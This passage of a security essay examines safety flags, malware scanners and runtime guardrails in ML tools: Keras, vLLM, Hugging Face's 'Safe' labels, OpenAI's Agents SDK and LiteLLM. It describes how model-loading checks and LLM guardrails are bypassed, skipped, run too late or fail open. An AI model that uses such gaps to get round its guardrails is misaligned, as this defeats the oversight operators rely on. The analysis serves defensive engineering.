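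NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, had made a similar change almost six years earlier. It can store arrays of numbers without pickle, but needs pickle for arrays of arbitrary Python objects. In April 2019, version 1.16.3 changed the default of `allow_pickle` from True to False when loading files. Users can see from the flag's name that they are permitting pickle, but only those who know what pickle does will recognise the danger.

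A library's safe default does not protect users if the software they use to call the library overrides it. In the Keras fault from the bug bounty report, Keras called NumPy's loading function with `allow_pickle=True`, which silently overrode the safer default NumPy had adopted years before.

### Three repairs to one promise in vLLM

vLLM is a popular open-source program for running language models on servers. It can load models from Hugging Face, where a model's repository may include Python files as well as weights, usually because the design is too new for standard libraries to support. An entry called `auto_map` in the repository's configuration tells the loader where to find that code. The `trust_remote_code` flag controls whether the loader may run it.

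This flag should be easier to enforce than `safe_mode`, because a user who sets `trust_remote_code=False` is refusing all remote code, so there is no need to distinguish safe code from unsafe code. Yet vLLM's developers had to fix the flag's enforcement three times in four months. The publication dates below come from *vllm — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, a list of the project's CVEs.

| CVE | Where vLLM ignored the refusal | Published | Fixed in |
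|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | Reading the configuration of one family of models | 1 December 2025 | 0.11.1 |
| CVE-2026-22807 | Finding the right class for a model at startup | 21 January 2026 | 0.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-27893 | Loading components of two other models | 26 March 2026 | 0.18.0 |

The first flaw was in code for Nemotron Nano VL, a model that handles images and text. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015*, this code ran whatever the `auto_map` entry pointed to without checking the flag. The entry could point to a second repository, so a user could inspect the first one, find nothing suspicious, and still run an attacker's code from the second.

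The second flaw was in the model registry, the part of vLLM that selects the class for a model. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010* (2026), the registry followed `auto_map` entries without checking the flag. The code they pointed to ran while the server was starting, before it accepted requests, so restricting who could send requests would not have helped.

In the third case, vLLM overrode the user's setting. Two files, for the models Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5, hardcoded `trust_remote_code=True` for loading the models' image-handling parts, so vLLM used that value even if the user had started the server with `--trust-remote-code=False`. Presumably a developer hardcoded it because these components needed their own code and would otherwise have failed to load. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) recommends passing on the user's setting and raising a clear error if a component cannot load without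 remote code.

The security company Rapid7 lists the hardcoded values under another number, CVE-2026-4944, and calls them an incomplete fix for the two earlier flaws. This is fair from a user's point of view, because someone who installed version 0.11.1 in December to make the flag work was still exposed to both of the other flaws. But the earlier repairs had not failed. OSV notes that both repairs were still in the code, and that the hardcoded values survived because they were on different code paths.

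All these routes led to functions that could fetch and run a repository's code, and each part of vLLM that called them had to check the flag first. Complete mediation, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, requires a system to check every access to every object. Putting one check where all the routes meet is the dependable way to do that. If each route has its own check, a developer who adds support for a new model can forget one, and the interface will look the same. The hardcoded values also affect several commercial Red Hat products, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

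Two more vLLM flaws, both published in June 2026 and fixed in version 0.22.0, involve closely related promises. OSV's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes a security check written as a Python `assert` statement, which stops a program if a condition is false. Python skips these statements in optimised mode, so an operator who turned on what looks like a performance setting also removed the check. The other flaw, OSV's *CVE-2026-47155*, affected operators who told vLLM to use a particular revision of a model, typically because they had reviewed it. vLLM could still load some of the code and weights from a different revision.

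### Checking at the wrong moment

Hugging Face's own libraries have also had trouble with `trust_remote_code`. Its Diffusers library, which loads image-generating models, checked the flag in a separate step from loading the code. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes flaws that the security company Zafran found in this arrangement. Diffusers checked a model's configuration after one request to the server and fetched the code with a second. If the repository changed between the two requests, the library ran a version it had not checked. In Zafran's tests the gap lasted about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only the first time a user downloaded a model.

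This is probably hard to exploit against a single victim, but Zafran pointed out that an attacker with a popular repository could change it briefly and compromise whoever was downloading it at the time. Other flaws in the group did not depend on timing, because the check and the loader could produce different results about whether a repository contained custom code, and in one case the library skipped the check when loading a copy already on the user's disk. Version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, moved the check to the step that loads the code, which closed all the variants Zafran had identified.

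A milder fault affected Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models. *Vulnerability Note VU#456290* (2026), from CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, concerns models that supply their own code for generating text. Transformers copied this code to the user's disk before asking whether the user trusted it. If the user said no, the library did not run the code but left it in a cache, where a later load that the user did trust might pick it up. When CERT/CC published the note on 1 September, Hugging Face had not released a patch or responded publicly.

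### "Models are code"

Google's security team gave up on `safe_mode` for a broader reason. It told Digregorio and colleagues that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible", because "models are code" and loading an untrusted model is like running untrusted code.

The reasoning is sound for loaders that try to restore any model a Python developer might invent. Such a loader has to rebuild many types of object, which means calling functions named in the file. A typical installation contains thousands of functions, and most of their developers never expected a stranger to choose the inputs. An attacker needs only one harmful combination that the filter's maintainers failed to anticipate. This fits the history of `safe_mode`, whose developers blocked bytecode, then outside packages, then unsuitable functions inside Keras, while researchers still found ways through. Digregorio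 and colleagues similarly conclude that the more a format can express, the more an attacker can do with it, whether the file uses pickle or JSON.

But a format doesn't have to express everything. ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, describes a model as a graph of operations from a predefined list, such as multiplying two arrays. A standard ONNX file cannot call an arbitrary Python function, because the format has no way to name one. The format can be even simpler for XGBoost, a library that builds models out of decision trees, because its models all have the same basic structure and its JSON files need to supply only the details.

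scikit-learn's documentation calls ONNX the "most secure solution" for saving models, but ONNX's own documentation makes no explicit security claims, and XGBoost's developers do not advertise their format as a security feature. Keras and Skops, which made the stronger claims, had the harder formats to protect.

Restricted formats have drawbacks. Many scikit-learn models cannot be converted to ONNX, and conversion discards the original Python object, so scikit-learn recommends the format only for making predictions. XGBoost's JSON files omit some of the settings needed to continue training. For distributed training, the XGBoost documentation recommends pickle, which carries the security risk that restricted formats are meant to avoid.

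A graph of operations can also be unsafe. TensorFlow's SavedModel is such a graph, and Digregorio and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues showing that TensorFlow's own operations can give a model access to files and the network. Safety depends on which operations are allowed. ONNX users can add operations from outside libraries, and each addition needs to be checked too.

For someone who only wants predictions from a common type of model, a restricted format therefore protects better than any flag on a general Python loader. A researcher who wants to modify and retrain an unusual model may not have that option, and should then treat the file as an untrusted program and open it on a machine that holds no passwords or private data.

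Google is right that no filter can reliably recognise every dangerous Python model, but that does not excuse every flaw in these tools. A loader can still refuse a file it cannot check. Keras's developers fixed the `.h5` flaw, which Google called infeasible to fix. vLLM could have obeyed a user's refusal to run a repository's code without judging whether that code was dangerous.

The argument also doesn't justify calling the flag `safe_mode`, a name that reassured users in a survey by Digregorio and colleagues and that Keras still uses in version 3.15.0. When Polkovnichenko reported the flaw in Keras's allowlist, the suggested remedies included a new flag called `block_all_lambda`, which would reject any model containing a Lambda layer. Users could tell from that name roughly what the code would block, and would have less reason to assume that it blocked everything else.

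## The "Safe" label on files no scanner could read: Hugging Face

Unlike Keras, which used the word "safe" for a setting, Hugging Face applies it to files, in a label people can see before downloading them. The hub runs several scanners on each upload, and most practitioners Digregorio and colleagues surveyed said this made them more comfortable loading a stranger's model. But in the same team's tests, two files labelled "Safe" were working exploits in a format that none of the scanners supported.

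### From four scanners to one label

At the time of the tests, Hugging Face showed results from four scanners:

- Picklescan, an open-source tool, lists what a pickle file would import and looks for dangerous functions. It reports other files as "not a pickle".
- ClamAV is a general antivirus program that looks for known malware.
- Guardian, from the security company Protect AI, compares a model file with a catalogue of threats to particular formats.
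- JFrog's scanner extracts code embedded in a model and analyses what it would do.

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* documentation page states that every file goes through a malware scanner each time someone changes a repository. A file with neither an "ok" nor an "infected" badge may be waiting for a scan, being scanned, or affected by a scanning error. The page does not cover a scan that finishes normally on a file the scanner cannot interpret.

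Hugging Face also used the most severe of the four results as the final label. If one scanner returned "Unsafe" and the other three found nothing, the label was "Unsafe". If no scanner reported a problem, the label was "Safe". A reasonable user would infer from "Safe" that at least one scanner had checked the file for the kinds of harm a model file can do.

### The upload test

Digregorio and colleagues asked Hugging Face for permission to upload malicious models. The company agreed, provided it was for security research, and asked to hear about anything interesting. The researchers then uploaded their exploits for the three Keras and three Skops flaws without disguising them. Each one opened a shell, which lets an attacker run commands on the computer. The flaws had been public for several weeks, so the scanning companies had some time to respond.

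For comparison, the researchers uploaded Keras models with no Lambda layer, with a Lambda layer that did nothing, and with one that opened a shell, each in the old and new formats. The old-format file with the malicious layer was also the exploit for the ignored `safe_mode` flag, so counting it once gives 11 different files.

| Uploaded file | Picklescan | ClamAV | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
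|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras exploit that calls an outside function | not a pickle | No issue | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras exploit that turns safe mode off | not a pickle | No issue | Suspicious | Queued | none |
| Malicious Lambda layer, `.h5` | not a pickle | No issue | no result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer, `.keras` | not a pickle | No issue | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
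| Harmless Lambda layer (two files) | not a pickle | No issue | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer (two files) | not a pickle | No issue | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| Skops exploits that pass the user's review (two files) | not a pickle | No issue | No issue | not a model | Safe |
| Skops exploit for model cards, a pickle file | not a pickle | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

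Hugging Face labelled four of the seven malicious files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and left one unlabelled. It also labelled two of the four harmless files "Unsafe".

The two exploits labelled "Safe" were `.skops` files. Protect AI had no threat definitions for Skops and JFrog did not support the format, although Hugging Face had introduced it as a safer way to share models. JFrog wrongly reported "not a model", but a careful reader might have guessed from this that the scanner had not analysed the file. Protect AI reported "No issue", the same result it returned for files it had checked properly, so readers could not tell that this file had not been.

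A "Not a pickle" result could also be wrong. The exploit for model cards was an ordinary pickle file with a `.skops` extension. Picklescan flagged the same file when the researchers renamed it with a `.pkl` extension, so it was relying on the extension, while Skops chose its loader based on the file's contents.

The scans of Lambda layers produced both false positives and false negatives. In the `.keras` format, Protect AI marked the harmless layer "Suspicious" and found no issue with the malicious one. JFrog marked both "Unsafe", and its report on the harmless layer referred to malicious code that was not there.

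The file with no label was stuck in JFrog's queue, and uploading it again did not help. Protect AI had already marked it "Suspicious", but Hugging Face did not compute a final label until every scanner had returned a result. The hub could therefore withhold the "Safe" label when a scan was incomplete, but it did not do so when a scanner had finished without being able to read the file.

### Why the rule produces "Safe"

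The published results fit a rule that scores each result and converts the highest score back into a label. "Unsafe" would score 2, "Suspicious" 1, and everything else 0, including "not a pickle" and "not a model".

For a `.skops` exploit, all four results become 0. The highest is therefore 0, so the label must be "Safe". A Keras model with no Lambda layer gets the same zeros and label, even though two specialised scanners examined it. Once "not a model" has been converted to 0, later steps in the calculation cannot distinguish "nothing found" from "not examined". A malicious file in a new format would also be labelled "Safe", unless it contained something one of the scanners recognised.

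The rule fails open, as the invented `safe_ask` wrapper did with the Finnish message. The obvious fix is to add a separate "Not scanned" state, but where it is added matters.

One option is to rank "not examined" above "no issue" and below "Suspicious". The `.skops` exploits would then correctly be labeled "Not scanned". But the plain Keras models would get the same label, because Picklescan returns "not a pickle" for them. Most people would soon learn to ignore it.

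A better rule would ignore any scanner that could not examine the file, show the most severe of the remaining results, and show "Not scanned" if none remained. With the existing scanners, this rule would still label the `.skops` files "Safe", because Picklescan and JFrog would drop out but the "No issue" results from ClamAV and Protect AI would remain. Protect AI would also have to return "unsupported format", and Hugging Face would have to show ClamAV's result separately, as a check for known malware.

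| Rule | Plain Keras model | `.skops` exploit |
|---|---|---|
| "Not examined" ranks equal to "no issue" | Safe | Safe |
| "Not examined" ranks above "no issue" | Not scanned | Not scanned |
| Leave out scanners that report they could not examine the file | Safe | Safe |
| As above, with unsupported formats reported and ClamAV shown separately | Safe | Not scanned |

Only the last rule distinguishes the two files, and both the scanning companies and Hugging Face would have to make changes to apply it. Even under that rule, "No issues found" would be a more accurate label than "Safe" for the Keras model.

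*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from eBay, recorded "clean", "not applicable" and "scan incomplete" as separate outcomes. It tested three scanners, including Protect AI's open-source ModelScan, on 135 groups of pickle and PyTorch files already known to be malicious or clean. ModelScan was right every time it reached a verdict, but it reached one for only 67 groups. The 68 it left undecided included 48 of the 70 malicious groups. If a hub treated those unfinished scans as clean, it would label all 48 "Safe". The test files were artificial, so the proportion among real uploads could be very different.

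### What the scanners catch

Hugging Face received too many uploads for anyone to inspect by hand. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Many of these reports were probably false alarms, but Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier research that found 91 malicious models on the hub in three months.

There is also a good argument for showing the most severe result, because a majority vote among the four scanners would have passed all three files in the upload test. Only Protect AI caught the Keras exploit that called an outside function, and only JFrog caught the malicious Lambda layers. Protect AI's success suggests that publishing flaws helps, because Hugging Face had announced new Protect AI threat definitions that cited this CVE.

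When JFrog (2025) joined the hub's scanners in March 2025, it described a model that the existing scanners had marked safe. When loaded, the model fetched and opened a second, malicious model. SecurityBrief Asia reported that JFrog had found 25 malicious models that no other scanner had detected. JFrog sells scanning and had an interest in making its rivals look weak, but it named the model it described, so others could check it.

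JFrog also reported that over 96% of the models marked "Unsafe" because of pickle scanning were false positives. At least 28,000 more were marked "Suspicious", including one with three million downloads a month. JFrog blamed scanners that flagged models for containing a Lambda layer without analysing the code inside, but its own scanner later marked the do-nothing Lambda layers "Unsafe" in the upload test. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that some models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face are not malicious, and that some malicious ones are not marked. Hugging Face users have to go to JFrog's website to read this warning.

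### New scanners and measurements from 2026

Hugging Face has since added more scanning. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files with many security tools, announced that its results would appear on the hub with links to full reports. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, provides an updated version with detection designed for the hub's files. These additions make it more likely that some scanner will recognise a threat, but they do not by themselves let the combined label show that no scanner could read a file.

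The hub's pickle scan has its own labels. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 9,544 files that needed pickle to load. The scan had marked 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Manual inspection showed that all 21 "unsafe" files were harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, which use `getattr`, a common Python function that attackers can also use. JFrog had identified the same cause of false alarms in March 2025.

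The other 685 files, about 7%, had no valid scan result. One of them came from IBM and had 2.6 million downloads a month. The researchers found nothing malicious in these files either, but their number shows that missing scan results are common even among popular models.

Qin and colleagues also ran scanners on their own computer, using 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The percentages below cover only the files each scanner managed to scan.

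| Scanner | Files scanned | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

PickleScan's count of zero missed files leaves out seven malicious files in the researchers' collection that it could not scan at all. DITTO, the researchers' own tool, traces how a pickle file would use each function and uses a language model to assess whether that use is legitimate. It did much better, but its accuracy depended on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, it missed 24 malicious files.

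*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports somewhat worse detection on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files from PickleBall, an earlier dataset that also supplied about a third of the files Qin and colleagues used. PickleScan missed five malicious files and ModelScan missed nine, and each raised 16 false alarms. One file counted as a miss for both scanners was actually harmless and had been wrongly listed as malicious, so the correct figures are four and eight. These experiments tested the scanners separately, so they do not give an error rate for Hugging Face's combined label.

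False alarms also make it harder to say how many dangerous models people use. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) found that 22% of 16,977 models flagged in Protect AI's database still appeared in code on GitHub. The paper describes all 16,977 as vulnerable. But the flagged model most often used as a base for new ones was Ultralytics/YOLO11, and Qin and colleagues judged its use of `getattr` to be harmless. Another flagged model, a text classifier, had 24 fine-tuned variants, most of which had not been scanned.

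Confirmed attacks are rare relative to the size of the hub. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, searched all 3.27 million public model repositories on 26 November for malware in GGUF files, which are used to run language models on personal computers. The search found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads.

Two days earlier, an account had published a fake model designed to steal passwords and keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the same account returned five hours later with a repository that contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. The company disabled all 13 repositories involved that day, and JFrog, which had discovered them, found no sign of a real victim. Until then, a visitor who saw no warning could not tell whether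 the scanners had found nothing in the code or had not examined it.

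## Guardrails that start too late or never run: OpenAI Agents SDK and LiteLLM

Hugging Face's scanners inspect a model before anyone runs it. A guardrail checks what passes through an application while it runs, so even a correct verdict is of little use if it arrives after the agent has acted. By default, OpenAI's Agents SDK starts the agent and the check on the user's message at the same time. LiteLLM, a popular gateway between applications and language models, has failed to run guardrails on some requests even though administrators had attached them to the model.

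### Three places to put a check

The OpenAI Agents SDK is a library for Python and JavaScript. An agent built with it works in a loop. The model replies either with an answer or with a request to use a tool, such as a function that cancels an order. The SDK runs the tool, gives the model the result and asks for the next reply. Developers can add guardrails at three points:

- An input guardrail reads the user's message.
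- An output guardrail reads the agent's final answer.
- A tool guardrail reads the arguments of a tool call before the tool runs, and the result afterwards.

The developer writes each guardrail as a function, which often calls a smaller, cheaper model to make the judgment. To stop the run, the function sets a value called a tripwire, and the SDK raises an exception such as `InputGuardrailTripwireTriggered`. The developer's program has to catch the exception and determine what to tell the user. A tool guardrail can also reject a single tool call without stopping the run.

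The sample tool guardrail in *Guardrails*, OpenAI's guide to the JavaScript version, is named `block_secrets`. It rejects a call if the text contains "sk-", the prefix of OpenAI's own keys. It would also reject "task-force", and it would let a password through. Sample code doesn't have to do better than that, but a developer who copies the function also copies a name that overstates what it does.

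### An 800-millisecond check

Suppose a customer-support agent has a tool for cancelling orders and an input guardrail that takes 800 milliseconds to check a message. A user sends a message that the guardrail will reject, and the model takes 500 milliseconds to decide to cancel an order. The result depends on which of the SDK's two input guardrail modes is in use.

| Time | Parallel mode (default) | Blocking mode |
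|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Guardrail and agent both start | Only the guardrail starts |
| 500 ms | The SDK runs the tool and cancels the order | The guardrail is still working |
| 800 ms | The guardrail trips and the SDK raises an exception | The guardrail trips and the SDK raises an exception |
| Outcome | The order is gone | The agent never started |

Both modes raise the same type of exception, which a developer could easily take to mean that the agent did nothing.

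Blocking mode delays every request, including harmless ones. If the agent needs 2 seconds to answer, the user waits 2 seconds in parallel mode and 2.8 seconds in blocking mode. A compromise would be to start the agent and the guardrail together but hold back tool calls until the guardrail finishes. The order would then wait 300 milliseconds, from the 500-millisecond mark to the 800-millisecond mark, and the user would get an answer after 2.3 seconds. The rejected message would still use some model tokens, but the agent could not change anything outside the conversation before the guardrail finished.

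### "Intended/documented behavior"

On 29 March 2025, within weeks of the SDK's first releases, a user objected to the parallel design. *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* (rach, 2025) proposed code that would finish the check before the agent's first step, using the example of an agent with access to a file system and a guardrail against deleting files. A maintainer, rm-openai, closed the proposal three days later, calling the parallel start "the intended/documented behavior" and suggesting that developers who needed a check first could write one in ordinary Python before starting the agent. When rach asked why, rm-openai cited latency, explaining that if the guardrail finds nothing wrong, the agent has already made progress.

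As of September 2025, OpenAI described input guardrails in its reference pages as checks that run "in parallel to the agent's execution", but promised in the same entry that execution "will immediately stop" when the tripwire triggers. In *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, adeelmc reported that execution did not stop immediately in version 0.1.0, and that OpenAI's own dashboard showed tools running after the exception.

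These are two separate faults. In the example, the design allows a tool to run at 500 milliseconds, but a tool that starts at 900 milliseconds contradicts the reference page. The only evidence for the second fault is one user's traces, which may have shown work already under way. adeelmc also expected no tools to run at all, which a parallel check cannot guarantee even if it stops the agent instantly.

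The maintainers later added an option, `run_in_parallel`, which developers can set to False to make the guardrail finish before the agent starts. RVV-karma (2025) submitted documentation for it in November 2025. The default remained True, and Arcjet, a security company that compares its own product with OpenAI's guardrails, still listed True as the default in September 2026.

OpenAI has improved its warnings more than its default setting. The introduction to the Python guide, also titled *Guardrails*, says that a cheap guardrail can stop an expensive model from running, but now adds that this holds for blocking guardrails. The guide later warns that in parallel mode the agent may have used tools before the SDK cancels it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking mode when starting the agent would be too costly or risky.

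Reducing latency is a good reason to run OpenAI's example guardrail in parallel, since it only stops customers from getting help with their maths homework. If that check finishes late, the company has paid for part of an unwanted answer. Latency is a poor reason to do the same with rach's guardrail against deleting files. The SDK can't distinguish between these kinds of guardrail, so its default has to suit one of them. By Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning, it should suit the second, because developers will notice slow replies if a check blocks unnecessarily, but may not notice that a parallel check should have blocked until a file is missing.

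The meaning of "parallel" also varies between products. In NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library, it means running several checks at the same time. *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* says that developers have to enable this themselves, and warns that checks that alter the text can produce wrong results when they run together.

### A sample with the condition reversed

In March 2026, the homework guardrail in OpenAI's JavaScript guide contained this line:

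```javascript
tripwireTriggered: result.finalOutput?.isMathHomework === false
```

The condition is backwards. When a customer asks for help with an equation, `isMathHomework` is true, so the comparison with `false` fails and the guardrail lets the request through, but it trips when a customer asks about a late parcel. The sample includes a test message about solving an equation, so anyone who ran it would have seen "Guardrail didn't trip - this is unexpected". A developer who adapted the code without running it would soon have noticed the error, because the guardrail would block every legitimate customer.

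The Python sample never had the comparison with `false`, and as of November 2026 the same JavaScript example in *Guardrails and human review* compares with `true`. This works when the checking agent returns a final output. If it returns none, the `?.` produces an undefined value, which is not equal to `true`, so the tripwire stays off and the request goes through. The JavaScript example therefore fails open, much like the invented `safe_ask` wrapper. The Python sample would raise an error at the same point.

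### First agent, last agent

The OpenAI Agents SDK runs an input guardrail only if its agent is the first in the chain, and an output guardrail only if its agent produces the final answer. But developers attach these guardrails to individual agents, which suggests that a guardrail protects its agent anywhere in the chain.

Suppose a reception agent passes customers to a refunds agent, a step OpenAI calls a handoff. A developer puts an input guardrail on the refunds agent because that agent handles money. When a customer arrives through reception, the guardrail does not run. An output guardrail on the reception agent would not run either, since the refunds agent gives the final answer. OpenAI documents both limits. It explains that guardrails are set on individual agents because different agents tend to need different ones, and keeping the code together makes it easier to read. But a developer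 could easily take this setting to mean that the guardrail runs whenever its agent does.

OpenAI tells developers who need a check on every custom tool call to use tool guardrails instead. But these cover only tools that developers write as functions. They do not cover handoffs or OpenAI's hosted tools, such as web search and the code interpreter. They also do not cover the built-in tools that run shell commands, edit files and operate a computer, which are among the most dangerous tools an agent can have.

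For shell commands and edits, OpenAI recommends human approval, which pauses the run until the application accepts or rejects the call. This is a stronger control as long as someone is there to review the calls. The sample code prints "Approval required" but then approves every pending call automatically, so developers have to replace the automatic approval with code that asks a person. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI also advises separate limits on file and network access, and tells developers to fail closed if a reviewer does not respond.

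### LiteLLM guardrails that wait for someone to ask

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway. Applications send it requests in a common format, and it forwards them to whichever model provider the administrator has chosen. An organisation can therefore put its guardrails in one place instead of in every application. The administrator describes them in a configuration file:

```yaml
guardrails:
  - guardrail_name: "pii-check"
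    litellm_params:
      guardrail: presidio
      mode: "pre_call"
```

Presidio looks for personal data, and `pre_call` means before the request goes to the model. LiteLLM does not run this check on every request by default, though most readers would infer that it does. According to LiteLLM's *Guardrails*, `default_on` is False unless the administrator changes it, so the gateway runs the guardrail only when something names it, such as the request itself or the settings of a user's key. Before version 1.111.0, LiteLLM did not reject unknown guardrail names when an administrator saved them, so a typing error could presumably leave a key without the guardrail its settings appeared to require.

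LiteLLM's `during_call` mode, which has no equivalent in the Agents SDK, runs the guardrail alongside the model but holds the reply until the guardrail finishes. In the earlier timeline, the model's request to cancel the order would be ready at 500 milliseconds, but the application would never receive it. This mode suits checks for forbidden requests but not for personal data, because the provider has already received the text by the time the guardrail finishes.

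### Guardrails attached to a model

Administrators can also attach a guardrail to a particular model. LiteLLM recommends this for organisations that run one model on their own machines, rent another, and want to keep personal data away from the rented one. In November 2026, the sample configuration below that advice instead attached a text-moderation guardrail to the rented model, in a mode that runs after the call. It defined a Presidio guardrail for personal data but did not attach it to any model or turn on `default_on`. Anyone who copied the sample would send personal data to the provider unless each request named the Presidio guardrail. The sample also had the wrong comment, "Will mask credit card numbers", beside a setting that blocks people's names.

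Even a correct configuration did not always work. When a request arrives, LiteLLM decides roughly like this whether to run a guardrail:

```python
def should_run_guardrail(guardrail, request):
    return guardrail.default_on or guardrail.name in request.guardrails
```

For guardrails attached to a model, another function must first copy their names into the request's list. If it doesn't, `should_run_guardrail` returns False, just as it does for a guardrail that wasn't requested, so the result doesn't indicate an error to LiteLLM.

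A user reported that guardrails attached to a model had no effect, and the first repair covered only checks before the model call. In March, michelligabriele (2026) found in *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call* that LiteLLM copied the guardrails' names for streamed replies but not for replies delivered whole. The repair added five lines. In June, CodSpeed's *fix(proxy): merge model-level guardrails before pre_call_hook* listed another proposed repair to the checks before the call. LiteLLM's *v1.88.3* release notes, from the same month, describe the opposite fault, in which these guardrails ran their first check more than once.

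As with vLLM's `trust_remote_code`, several routes each needed the same step, and some of them lacked it.

A guardrail can also run but apply the wrong rules. Amazon's Bedrock service lets customers set different rules for text going into a model and text coming out. shivamrawat1 (April 2026) explained in *fix(bedrock_guardrails): use Bedrock OUTPUT source for apply_guardrail when scanning model responses* that LiteLLM labelled complete replies as input when it sent them to Bedrock. Bedrock therefore never applied a rule against names in the output, and reported nothing to block. A log of which guardrails had run would not have shown the problem.

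Theory Delta's *Your LLM gateway will silently overspend your budget and bypass your guardrails* (2026) collects further problems reported by LiteLLM users, including guardrails that appeared in the dashboard but never ran. The title is stronger than the evidence, which consists of individual bug reports and doesn't show how many installations they affected.

### Routes and formats outside the check

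Some gaps are deliberate, such as the one in LiteLLM's pass-through endpoints, which forward requests to a provider's own interface without translating them. In December 2025, LiteLLM's *Guardrails on Pass-Through Endpoints* stated that guardrails, including organisation-wide ones, do not run on these endpoints unless the administrator enables them for that endpoint. The main guide says `default_on: true` runs a guardrail "on every request", so an administrator would have to read both pages to learn of the exception.

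Coverage also depends on the format of the request, as documented by Fiddler, a company whose guardrail plugs into LiteLLM. Coding agents such as Claude Code resend the whole conversation with each request, in a format that Anthropic designed. The conversation includes the arguments of earlier tool calls, which may contain passwords. Older versions of LiteLLM did not extract these arguments from requests in Anthropic's format, so Fiddler never received them, though it did receive the same arguments in OpenAI's format. Fiddler advises administrators to treat the arguments in Anthropic's format as unscanned in any LiteLLM version before 1.103.0. The results of tool calls, such as the contents of a file the agent has read, reached the guardrail only from version 1.97.0.

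The configuration file is the same in versions that scan this text and versions that do not. The administrator sees the name of another company's guardrail, but the gap is in the gateway, and only the gateway's maintainers can close it.

### Streaming

Most chat applications stream the model's answer, showing each piece as it arrives. An output guardrail can't check the answer until it is complete, and by then the user has read most of it.

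According to Fiddler, with LiteLLM's default settings the first words of a response reach the application in about a second, while Fiddler's check can take up to twelve. If the check decides to block the response, the application has already received the full text with a success status code, and LiteLLM adds an error message at the end. A phone number that the check decides to remove has also already been sent. NeuralTrust, which also offers a guardrail for LiteLLM, calls this "detection after the fact, not prevention". Checks on the user's message still work normally because they finish before the model starts.

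Until the March 2026 repair, the fault in guardrails attached to a model made this problem worse. Their output check ran on streamed replies, usually too late to stop anything, but skipped complete replies, which it could have stopped.

LiteLLM has an optional mode that checks text before releasing it, but the mode covers only one type of request. When Fiddler tested it with its own guardrail, the reply broke off and the connection failed. For now, Fiddler recommends turning streaming off where the output check has to be reliable.

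Other products describe their limits more plainly. Portkey, a competing gateway, calls its output guardrails on streamed replies "informational only". OpenAI Guardrails, a library separate from the guardrails in the Agents SDK, delivers the complete answer by default. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* labels this mode "safe" and streaming "less safe", which warns developers choosing between the two.

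When a developer enables streaming in the OpenAI Agents SDK, output guardrails and parallel-mode input guardrails can't block text the user has already seen. An input guardrail in blocking mode can still block, because it finishes before the agent produces anything to stream. Theory Delta's *Enabling streaming in the OpenAI Agents SDK* (2026) overlooks this mode when it argues that the SDK's guardrails no longer block anything once streaming is enabled.

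### When the guardrail itself breaks

Guardrails often run on another company's servers, so a gateway needs a rule for outages. LiteLLM's rules are mostly strict. For guardrails that connect through its general-purpose interface, LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* describes two settings for handling failures, both of which block requests by default. Setting `fail_on_error` to false lets a request through after any guardrail error. LiteLLM clearly warns administrators about this option, marking it "danger" and calling it "a complete bypass on failure". It also logs each bypass at the highest severity level.

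The setting names are less consistent than the defaults. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* page uses `unreachable_fallback`, like the general interface, but for Vigil Guard it also covers invalid responses. The *PANW Prisma AIRS* page uses `fallback_on_error`, and LiteLLM documents `block_on_error` for XecGuard.

| Guardrail | Setting | Default | What the permissive value lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| General interface | `unreachable_fallback` | Fail closed | Requests when the guardrail is unreachable |
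| General interface | `fail_on_error` | Fail closed | Requests after any guardrail error |
| Vigil Guard | `unreachable_fallback` | Fail closed | Requests when the guardrail is unreachable or its response is invalid |
| Prisma AIRS | `fallback_on_error` | Fail closed | Requests when the guardrail is unavailable |
| XecGuard | `block_on_error` | Fail closed | Requests when the guardrail fails |
| Fiddler's own checks | `failure_mode` | Fail open | Requests when a check inside Fiddler times out, fails or receives too much text |

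The last row can undo the first two. If one of Fiddler's internal checks times out, Fiddler by default still sends LiteLLM a normal response, and the request proceeds. LiteLLM receives no error, so its strict settings don't take effect. The interface allows three verdicts, which are block, modify and do nothing. It has no verdict for "could not check", the same gap that let Hugging Face label unreadable files "Safe". Fiddler says it keeps the open default for compatibility with existing installations, but its recommended configuration sets `failure_mode` to closed.

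OpenAI Guardrails also makes strict error handling optional. According to OpenAI's documentation, developers have to set `raise_guardrail_errors` to True to get an exception when a guardrail fails to execute.

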